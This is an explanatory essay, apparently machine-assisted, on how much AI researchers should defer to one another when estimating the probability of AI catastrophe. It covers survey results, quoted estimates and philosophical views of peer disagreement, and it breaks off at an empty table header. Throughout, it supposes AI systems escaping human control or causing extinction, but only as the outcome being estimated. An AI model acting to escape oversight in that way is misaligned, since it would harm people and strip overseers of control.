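# How much should researchers defer to one another when estimating the probability of AI catastrophe?

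## What is a researcher deciding when they defer on AI risk?

Deferring means changing a credence or a choice because of what someone else believes, rather than because of the reasons they give. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Anyone who takes a doctor's word for a diagnosis defers. An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction or a comparably lasting loss of human control. Deciding whether to defer about its probability is harder, because researchers who have read the same papers give estimates ranging from far below 1% to above 90%.

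Suppose a researcher has worked through the evidence and estimates a 20% probability of AI catastrophe. She then learns that a colleague who knows what she knows estimates 0.1%. Before learning this, she would have said he was about as likely as she was to be right on the question. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer. Because the definition depends on what she thought of him before the disagreement, she can't stop counting him as a peer merely because his answer differs from hers.

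The two estimates are about 20 percentage points apart, but the gap is clearer in odds. The odds of an event are p divided by (1 minus p), so hers are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and his are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. Her odds are about 250 times his. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, roughly −1.4 for her and −6.9 for him. They are useful for arguments about evidence because, by Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds wherever a person starts. To bring her colleague up to 20%, the researcher would need evidence about 250 times more probable in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Moving someone from 10% to 20% takes evidence only 2.25 times more probable, while moving them from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence about 10 times more probable. "Meeting halfway" is also ambiguous, since the midpoint is about 10% if they average their probabilities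 and about 1.6% if they average their log odds.

Now suppose the colleague explains his reasoning, and one of his arguments exposes a flaw in hers. If she drops to 12% because the argument is good, she has not deferred to him, since she would have moved just as far had she read it in an anonymous note. She defers if she then moves further simply because someone with his knowledge and judgement believes what he does. Her independent impression is the credence she reaches from the evidence and arguments before adjusting for what others believe, here 12%. Her all-things-considered credence is the one she holds after adjusting, which might be 5%. She can hold both without contradiction if she keeps track of which is which.

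### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers, AI Impacts, had approached about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part. One question asked what probability they put on advances in AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts ran another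 round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025.

Later surveys have mostly asked about something other than a probability. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 (10%) responded, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point agreement scale. 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and the mean rating was 3.13, close to neutral. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Those two views are consistent, which shows how poorly such ratings translate into a probability. Safety researchers gave the "overstated" item an average rating of 1.57 and industry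 respondents 3.57, although the safety group had only about ten people.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The survey included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) reports that existential threat was not the main answer. But someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% may consider it the gravest outcome and still worry more about harms they regard as nearly certain.

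AI researchers appear more alarmed in the newest survey. More than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But support for a slowdown is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it while putting the probability of catastrophe at 2% or at 50%.

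Estimates can differ greatly between groups of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, answered in bands instead of typing a number, and saw a question with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. The comparison cannot show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

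Public statements are even less systematic. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, warned publicly about the danger of AI, and others in the field gave numerical estimates. Some recent estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several others.

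| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | a decade | none reported | Wennerberg |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported | none reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none reported | none reported | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
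| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | "maybe 20%" | normal life becomes impossible, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | one year | none reported | Wennerberg |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | none reported | Scribner |
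| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "doom" | none reported | none reported | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none reported | none reported | Scribner |

Not everyone gives a figure. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and Hinton himself calls such numbers wild guesses. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people spoke because they had something to say, often in response to one another. They are not a random sample, so a median of the table would describe only the people in it.

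### Numbers that answer different questions

Not all of this spread reflects disagreement. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older discussion of such figures, a contributor who had compiled a database of estimates warned that most are not directly comparable, because people define the question differently and attach different caveats.

Estimates of AI risk differ most visibly in the outcome they cover. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who expects AI systems to take over but leave most people alive will give a high probability of doom if it includes loss of control and a low one if it means only extinction.

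The time horizon can matter as much. Shlegeris's 20% covers a single year. If that yearly risk persisted for ten years, the cumulative risk would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, though the original statement doesn't imply that it would persist. The 2023 question gave no date, so a respondent could think of the next decade or the next thousand years, and researchers' timelines for advanced AI differ by decades.

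Williams's 70% is also conditional on governments and companies neither regulating AI nor slowing down together. Someone who gave that condition a one-in-five chance could accept the 70% and still get only 14% from that scenario. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey partly for a similar reason. He objected in Scientific American that some of its questions required respondents to assume that someone will build advanced AI.

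Some newer studies state the scenario that each forecast assumes. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 272 experts judged each risk under two scenarios. Under one of them, the current business path, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, according to the chart that Scribner reproduces. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be roughly 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The same experts made both forecasts, so quoting one expert on rapid progress and another on slow progress could make two people who agree appear to disagree.

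The two colleagues at lunch may turn out to agree completely. Suppose she was answering this question: if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task by 2100, how likely is AI to cause extinction or a lasting loss of human control by that date? She says 20%. He was answering another: how likely is AI to cause human extinction within ten years? He says 0.1%. Let them share three further beliefs. Both give a 50% chance that anyone builds such AI by 2100, and neither sees a route to catastrophe without it. Both think that a tenth of the risk up to 2100 falls in the next ten years. And both think that one catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, whenever it came, while the rest would leave survivors without control. Her figure then converts into his:

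0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If he had answered her question, he would have said 20%. If she had moved her estimate towards his 0.1%, she would have deferred to him over a disagreement they did not have.

Aligning statements this way requires knowing the intermediate beliefs behind them, which none of the statements in the table include. It also can't remove all of the disagreement. The researchers in the 2023 survey all read the same words, yet the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread must come from the missing date and from different ideas of "disempowerment", but only very odd readings could make 0% and 70% mean the same thing. Wording had a smaller effect in the same survey. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question. In the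 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, generalist forecasters and domain experts also differed by roughly a factor of ten.

### Believing, reporting and acting

Suppose the colleagues have checked their definitions and still disagree. The researcher then has to decide whether her all-things-considered credence should stay at 20%, go to 0.1%, or settle somewhere between. The answer depends on how reliable her colleague is, what evidence each of them has that the other lacks, and what everyone else thinks and where they got their views.

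What she should report is a separate question, because other people will use her number. Suppose a funder with no view of her own averages the two colleagues' estimates. If both give their independent impressions, she gets about 10%. But if the researcher has already moved halfway towards her colleague and reports 10%, the funder averages that with his 0.1% and gets about 5%. His opinion then carries three quarters of the weight, and the funder has no way to notice. The researcher can prevent this by reporting both her independent impression and her adjusted estimate, and labelling each.

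Large language models are an extreme case of reported estimates being based on other reported estimates. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of human answers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A reader who treated them as 241 independent opinions would be counting the same human estimates many times.

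Reporting a probability of catastrophe can also affect the outcome. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, separates people who give a high probability because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe from people who think it can but will not. If most are in the second group but listeners assume they are in the first, the high numbers may discourage efforts that would have reduced the risk. This gives researchers a reason to explain their estimates when they report them, but not to believe different ones.

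What a researcher should do depends on the stakes as well as her credence, so a large change in credence may not affect her decision. Suppose she is deciding whether to leave her current project to work on keeping AI systems under human control, and would switch at any credence above 1%. She would switch at 20%, 10% or 1.6%, and would stay only if she moved nearly all the way to her colleague's 0.1%.

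## Must you move towards a peer who disagrees?

The researcher at 20% and her colleague at 0.1% have checked their definitions, gone through each other's arguments, and still disagree. Conciliationism is the view that each should move substantially towards the other simply because the other disagrees. Steadfast views allow her to stay at or near 20%. Philosophers have mostly debated this using examples like restaurant bills and horse races, where it is easy to specify what two people know and how often each has been right.

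### The restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other is highly confident that it's $45. They have done this many times and usually agreed, and when they didn't, each was right about as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired tonight or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks it clear that the first diner should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He adds, a little more tentatively, that the diner should be about equally confident in the two answers.

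Most disputes are harder to settle than a sum, so Christensen also describes two meteorologists with equally good records who apply the same models to the same data, using judgement as well as calculation. One estimates a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. He argues that they too should move towards each other's estimates, and compares them to two people whose equally reliable watches show 4:10 and 4:20. At least one watch must be wrong, and wearing one of them is no reason to think the error is in the other.

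In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) states a general rule that he calls the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given before thinking the question through, supposing that the two of you would disagree in circumstances like these. If you would have said 50%, you should still say 50%. If you would have expected the other person to be right four times out of five, you should now think it 80% likely that she is right. The rule therefore covers better and worse judges as well as peers.

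The name is slightly misleading, because Elga does not tell people to average their probabilities. When two people assign different probabilities to a claim, he asks what you would have thought of the claim if you had known in advance what probability each of you would reach. The researcher would ask what probability she would have given to AI catastrophe if, before studying it, she had learned that she would say 20% and her colleague 0.1%. The answer might be near 10%, near 1.6% or somewhere else, depending on how one should combine probabilities.

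### The argument in steps

Applied to the two colleagues, the case for conciliationism runs as follows:

1. Before working on the question, she thought that if they came to disagree, each of them would be equally likely to be the one in error.
2. In deciding who is in error now, she may not rely on the reasoning under dispute.
3. Nothing outside that reasoning favours her. He has seen the same evidence, and he wasn't rushed, drunk or paid to reach his answer.
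4. So she should still think that each of them is equally likely to be in error.
5. If she thinks her estimate is as likely to be faulty as his, she can't reasonably stay as close to it as she was.
6. So she should move substantially towards him.

Philosophers use the name Independence for the rule that you can't rely on the disputed reasoning when judging someone who disagrees with you. In *Disagreement as evidence*, Christensen (2009) identifies a principle of this kind as the main point on which writers on the subject divide. Without it, the researcher could argue that because the evidence supports 20% and her colleague says 0.1%, he must have made a mistake. Anyone could dismiss any disagreement that way. Independence still lets her discount people's opinions for other reasons. If a friend is sure that her own child is the best violinist in the school, you can doubt her without having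 heard any of the children play, because parents tend to overrate their own children.

Elga argues for the same conclusion by asking what would happen if people did favour themselves. Two friends watch a horse race, each regarding the other as an equally good judge. One thinks horse A won and the other thinks horse B won. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. She could then be equally confident after every later race on which they disagreed. After 100 such races, she would expect to have been right about 70 times. Treating the races as independent, she would be more than 99.9% sure that she had been right more often than her friend. She could conclude that she is the better judge without ever finding out who won a race. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to reach this conclusion, even if she really is the better judge, because comparing their answers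 gave her no evidence of it.

One variant of the restaurant case seems to count against Independence. Suppose the friend announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Almost everyone agrees that the first diner can ignore this answer, but his reason seems to be that $450 is too much, which is what they disagree about. Christensen replies that the diner is relying instead on his knowledge that he has checked his answer against the total, a kind of check that hardly ever fails, and on good reason to think that his friend has not. Elga argues that, before dinner, the diner would have expected any answer that struck him as insane to be wrong.

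Elga adds that if the friend finds $43 just as insane, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such disagreements before, they should again consider each other equally likely to be right. People who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 90% often find each other's figures ridiculous, so that reaction is poor evidence of who is mistaken.

### Reading the evidence correctly

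The main steadfast reply is to reject Independence. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, asks why a researcher shouldn't treat her colleague's misreading of the evidence as the relevant difference between them. She can do so without thinking that she is cleverer or better informed, or that he will make such mistakes again. Similarly, one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game decisively. On this "right reasons" view, whoever has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep their estimate, and the other should change theirs.

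Kelly also argues that actual disagreement matters no more than some merely possible disagreement. If a tyrant killed everyone who held one side of a philosophical dispute, the survivors would all agree, but the dispute would be no closer to a solution. Kelly thinks that possible dissenters should trouble us only to the extent that they could give strong arguments, and that the same holds for actual dissenters, so we may as well assess the arguments directly. A conciliationist can answer that when capable people examine an argument and many of them reject it, we learn how easy it is to go wrong in assessing it, which we can't learn from dissenters we have only imagined.

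In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly gave up part of his earlier position because of an example in which a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to a colleague, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. A second, a third and a fourth colleague independently do the same, and eventually so does the whole profession. The proof is sound, but Kelly agrees that she should now be less confident. If all these opinions together should move her, the first should have moved her at least a little.

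Kelly's revised position, which he calls the total evidence view, is that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the evidence of how people have responded to it. He imagines two peers who share evidence that supports giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.2. One gives it 0.8 and the other 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks both should end up nearer to 0.2, because the original evidence still counts after they have learned each other's opinion, but he gives no formula for how much nearer. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, and if enough of them have judged independently, the original evidence hardly matters.

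In his best argument against equal weight, two people have evidence that supports a probability of 0.3, but one says 0.7 and the other says 0.9. They compare notes and settle on 0.8. The equal weight view implies that 0.8 is now reasonable for both, although neither had a reasonable credence before and each has learned only the other's mistaken estimate. Researchers could reach a confident forecast of doom this way if they were all frightened, or confidently dismiss the risk if they were all complacent.

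A conciliationist might say that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable belief, since people must also have judged the original evidence well. Kelly replies that if the peers at 0.8 and 0.2 both move to 0.5, they have the same credence and the same evidence, including the knowledge of what each first thought. Yet on this view, the person who started at 0.2 would be reasonable and the other would not. I find it hard to see how a conciliationist can avoid both problems without allowing that the original evidence still matters.

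It is hard to see how anyone could follow Kelly's view. He lets whichever colleague has read the evidence well move less, but each thinks that he or she has done so, and Kelly admits that people can't simply see whether they have reasoned correctly. He thinks a mathematical proof can withstand a colleague's doubts because it is about as strong as evidence gets. The evidence about whether future AI systems will escape human control consists largely of experiments on present systems, analogies, and arguments with many contestable steps. When evidence is that hard to read, Kelly's view gives more weight to how other capable people have read it. So the researcher should move towards her colleague on either view, though Kelly leaves open how far.

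It is also possible that neither of them has made a mistake. Kelly points out that equal weight seems to depend on the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim. If the same evidence made both 15% and 20% reasonable, it is unclear why two people at those figures would have to move. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who divide their credence between two diagnoses, one 65/35 and the other 35/65. The first doctor's favoured diagnosis requires an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for him to order it while admitting that his colleague's opposite view is just as well supported. Even someone who rejects uniqueness would struggle to argue that the same evidence makes both 0.1% and 20% reasonable, since the odds differ 250-fold.

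### Trusting yourself

Some philosophers defend holding firm on the grounds that everyone must trust their own mind. Christensen quotes Richard Foley, who says that when someone's opinion conflicts with mine, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". David Enoch argues that a person can't treat herself as just another measuring instrument, since she has to make up her mind from her own point of view. Ralph Wedgwood defends what Elga describes as a legitimate "egocentric epistemic bias". He argues that my own intuitions can guide my beliefs directly, while yours can guide them only through what I believe about you.

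Christensen answers Foley by considering the two meteorologists before they make their forecasts. Each already knows that, if they disagree, he will have his own reasoning vividly in mind and find it convincing, yet each still says that they would be equally likely to be wrong. So when they do disagree and each finds his own reasoning convincing, he has learned nothing that he hadn't already allowed for. Enoch can reply that the evidence itself counts against the other person, not the fact that he finds it convincing. But then Enoch is rejecting Independence, as Kelly does, and his case depends on whether that is acceptable.

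Jennifer Lackey's defence of holding firm is narrower. She thinks people should usually move when their belief is only modestly justified, but may hold firm when it is extremely well justified. Her reason is that I have a way of knowing that I am not joking, drunk or confused, and I can't know this about you in the same way. So if you deny a claim as well justified as "$450 is more than the whole bill", the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with you. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) counts Lackey and Wedgwood as moderately steadfast, because they accept that disagreement gives some reason to revise a belief.

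Confidence alone doesn't justify refusing to move towards a peer, as another of Christensen's examples from 2007 shows. He imagines two people who can simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. They are equally reliable and almost always right. When one sees a prime and the other doesn't, each should become less sure, however clear it looks. In any case, Lackey's exception offers little help with AI risk, because nobody's probability of catastrophe is nearly as secure as the claim about the bill.

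### Colleagues who seem wrong about everything nearby

If people gave equal weight to the views of every thoughtful friend who disagreed with them, it seems they would lose nearly all their convictions about politics and ethics. Elga replies that people in such disputes rarely regard their opponents as peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one in error.

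Beth could still be a peer by Kelly's definition, which requires only that two people know the same evidence and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. She is not a peer by Elga's definition, because Ann would not expect the two of them to be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. Elga even says that if Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should make Ann more confident.

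AI risk looks like this kind of dispute. People disagree about when advanced AI will arrive (timelines), how quickly it would go from matching humans to far surpassing them (takeoff), and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Someone who expects advanced AI soon, a fast takeoff and difficult alignment will usually think catastrophe fairly likely. If the researcher believes her colleague is wrong about all three, Elga's reasoning seems to let her keep her 20% estimate.

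It isn't clear how tightly such views cluster. Philosophers' views are less clustered than Elga's example suggests. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers, which found no large schools of thought. Two philosophers picked at random would probably disagree on about half of the survey's 100 questions.

But even tight clusters would not give the researcher a good reason to dismiss her colleague. On AI risk, the related questions are often the steps by which people reach their estimates. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at every task by 2100 and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, which multiply to 20%. He puts the same two chances at 5% and 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. They disagree about catastrophe because they disagree about timelines and alignment. If she calls him unreliable about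 catastrophe because she thinks he is wrong about timelines and alignment, she is using the disputed reasoning to discredit him. He can do the same to her, and both will become more confident.

Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat the whole cluster as one big question and ask how likely Beth is to get it right. He replies that this has no answer, because once Ann has set aside so much of her moral and political outlook, she has no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen, arguing that nobody can assess impartially who counts as a peer.

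That may be right about abortion, but it is less convincing about AI, because the researcher still has plenty of evidence for judging her colleague after she sets aside timelines, takeoff and alignment. She can ask whether he understands how developers train models, whether he spots errors in technical papers, and how his short-term predictions have turned out. If he forecast that progress would stall by a certain year and it did not, that counts against him for reasons he would have to accept. Elga also concedes that people who share much common ground may have to count each other as peers, or nearly so, and that his view calls for much more deference than most people show.

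Critics have accused Elga of telling people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He answers that everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that few people agree with their own side about everything. But if a researcher doesn't count her opponents as peers because of their views on timelines and alignment, most of her remaining peers will agree with her about catastrophe. If she then treats their agreement as further support, her confidence will rise partly because of how she chose her peers.

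### The outsider who splits the difference

In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis goes further than most conciliationists. He argues that in almost all cases, your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and those who know better, and that your own opinion should count for no more than any other peer's. Elga likewise accepts that if you have 99 genuine peers who judged independently, your own assessment should make up a hundredth of the total.

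Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are peers in every respect and have shared all their reasons for thinking that a tree is or isn't an oak. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows their credences and that they are peers, but he knows nothing about the tree. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 0.6. Lewis claims that over thousands of such trees, Oliver would do better this way than by leaning towards Adam or Beatrice. And since Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, they should do what Oliver does.

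The arithmetic supports part of this. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't, their errors are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and Oliver's is 0.36. Either way, Oliver's error is 0.04 lower than it would be on average if he picked one of their credences at random. But 0.6 may not be the best answer. If three quarters of the trees on which Adam and Beatrice disagree in this way are oaks, 0.75 would do better on average.

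Lewis also points out that Oliver could make money from their disagreement. He could buy a bet from Beatrice for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak, sell the same bet to Adam for 80 cents, and keep 40 cents whatever happens. Adam and Beatrice lose money as a pair, but this doesn't show that Adam, rather than Beatrice, should change his mind. They would be just as safe from Oliver if both said 0.8.

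A steadfast thinker accepts Oliver's answer but denies that Adam must give the same one. Kelly agrees that someone who, like Oliver, knows only the two opinions should split the difference, but Adam has also seen the leaves. Kelly thinks a weakness of the equal weight view is that it treats people who have the evidence like people who don't.

Lewis responds that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his full assessment of the leaves. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then adjusts back towards 0.8 because of the leaves, he counts them twice. Kelly made the opposite complaint in his earlier paper, arguing that if Adam already has all the evidence behind Beatrice's opinion, giving her opinion extra weight counts that evidence twice.

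Both complaints are overstated. Beatrice's opinion gives Adam evidence about how well he has read the leaves, which the leaves alone do not provide. And their estimates, 0.8 and 0.4, can leave out important differences in how they were reached. Suppose Adam found an acorn on a branch and checked it against a field guide, while Beatrice went by the general shape. Adam may use that difference without begging the question, because checking against a guide is usually the more reliable method whichever answer it gives. Without such a difference, Lewis's conclusion is much harder to resist.

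For questions outside one's own field, Lewis suggests finding the people best placed to answer, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. He is suspicious of people who dismiss the experts as biased, and asks, "How are you better?" An amateur may have the same biases and know less. This advice requires some care on AI risk, because having little confidence in any particular estimate is different from giving catastrophe a low probability. Someone who takes a midpoint between 20% and 0.1%, for example, may well end up at about 10%.

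### Peers who reject conciliationism

In his objection to conciliationism, Weatherson points out that the view is itself disputed. Many able philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist seems bound to become less confident in it. Christensen's 2013 paper gives the example of Connie, a conciliationist who is 99% sure of her view. She respects Steadman, who is equally sure of a steadfast view. After a long discussion, neither has persuaded the other, so her confidence in conciliationism drops to 50%.

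But now Connie thinks there is a 50% chance that the steadfast view is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99%. If she weights the two recommendations by her confidence in each view, she gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 75%. At 75% she is again more confident in conciliationism, so the same calculation lowers her confidence to about 62%. If she keeps repeating it, her confidence settles at about two thirds. Even so, Christensen finds the procedure bizarre, because the more confident she is in conciliationism, the more it lowers that confidence.

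A more serious worry is that conciliationism may be inconsistent. Suppose the researcher drops from 20% to 10% because she is a conciliationist. She then learns how many philosophers reject conciliationism and, as conciliationism requires, begins to doubt the view. If it was her only reason for moving to 10%, she should apparently go back towards 20%. Yet conciliationism still recommends 10%. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that conciliatory views, as usually stated, "stand refuted". He proposes that people should move towards their peers on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He thinks this exemption isn't special pleading, since any basic rule that recommended abandoning itself would give contradictory advice.

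Christensen objects that the reasoning behind a theory of disagreement is as fallible as the reasoning behind any other philosophical theory. Connie would have to think she was unusually lucky or unusually good at this one topic to be certain of her theory while better philosophers reject it. He also shows that the original problem extends far beyond conciliationism. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have studied it for a long time and independently reached the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But if enough such people rejected that modest principle, then by the same principle you should become less confident in it too. Kelly's total evidence view has the same problem, and only a completely steadfast view avoids it.

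In his 2026 paper, Christensen makes no exemption. He accepts that modest people may come to doubt that modesty is rational, but argues that they can reasonably stay modest. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing in a way you think is irrational. Christensen and others had defended it in cases where a person expects her modest beliefs to be more accurate than the ones she considers rational. He now thinks this defence fails in general, because a modest person will also defer to others about what accuracy is.

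His example is Armod, who is 95% confident about a disputed problem in decision theory and drops to 75% after learning how the experts are split. Armod then meets some more advanced students and defers to their views that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility and that the error of a credence is its distance from the truth. By that measure, Armod's expected error at 75% is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. At 95% it would be 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95, or 0.275. So he can't defend his 75% on the grounds that he expects it to be more accurate.

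Christensen thinks it is still reasonable. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the same measure makes certainty of heads look better than a credence of 60%, but nobody should be certain of heads. Armod became less confident because the experts' disagreement was evidence that he might be wrong, and his new doubts about what counts as rational do not remove that evidence. By contrast, someone who learns that low oxygen has probably made his calculations irrational should revise his answer, because people short of oxygen often get sums wrong. Christensen concludes that Armod's case is not a problem for conciliationism.

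*More hope for conciliationism* also defends the view, arguing that it probably follows if evidence about our own reliability should affect our other beliefs at all. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliationism than the view itself allows.

If Christensen is right, the researcher can keep her 10% while doubting the theory that led her there, because her colleague's disagreement is still a sign that she may have misread something. But the source of her doubts matters. Armod's students hold a theory on which evidence of error is irrelevant, so learning that he has violated it gives him no information about the problem he was working on. Kelly, however, thinks a rational person responds to what the evidence supports. If his arguments made the researcher doubt conciliationism, she has some reason to suspect that she gave up too much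 of her own reading of the evidence, and to move part of the way back towards 20%.

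## Who counts as a peer or a better judge on AI catastrophe?

Conciliationists say the researcher should move her estimate towards those of people who are about as likely as she is to be right, and further towards those of people who are more likely to be right. So she first has to work out who these people are. On most subjects, there are four good reasons to trust someone else's judgement.

The best reason to trust someone's judgment is a record of being right about the subject itself. A record on some other subject is much weaker evidence, because people who judge well in their own speciality often hold strange views outside it. Another reason is that the person belongs to a profession that weeds out people who are wrong. If a mathematician tells you something surprising about her own area, you can believe her without following the proof, since her colleagues would have noticed if she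 were often mistaken. That is less true of philosophy, where mistakes are harder to demonstrate. You might also trust someone whose arguments you have often checked and found sound, even if you can't fully follow the latest one. The least reliable reason is that someone is honest and much cleverer than you, since many of the cleverest people a few hundred years ago were superstitious.

Much of the argument about whom to trust on AI concerns superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in a large 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI. Some people in AI safety think superforecasters' views on AI should hardly count. They say superforecasters have predicted AI progress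 badly, forecasting contests select far less strictly than mathematics does, and few superforecasters know much about AI. They also doubt that superforecasters are much cleverer than the people who would defer to them. Some people who have worked with professional forecasters add that many of those forecasters had barely heard the arguments for AI catastrophe and showed no interest in them.

Others reply that the risk depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly businesses and armies adopt it, and how governments regulate it, and that nobody has the proven record these critics ask for on all three. A supposed expert may simply have strong opinions about one of them. If there are no clear experts, the researcher isn't one either, so she can't conclude that her own view deserves most of the weight.

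They also accuse the critics of circular reasoning. Superforecasters often start from how rarely new technologies have threatened to wipe people out. The critics think this is the wrong comparison, because advanced AI would be more like a new and cleverer species. But the two sides disagree about which comparison is right, and the principle of Independence forbids using a disputed point to decide who is the better judge. The critics can fairly answer that nobody can assess another person's arguments without using their own judgement. The researcher can still limit the circularity by looking at what each side predicted.

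### Records on AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct comparison. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI ability: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), understanding long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

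| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
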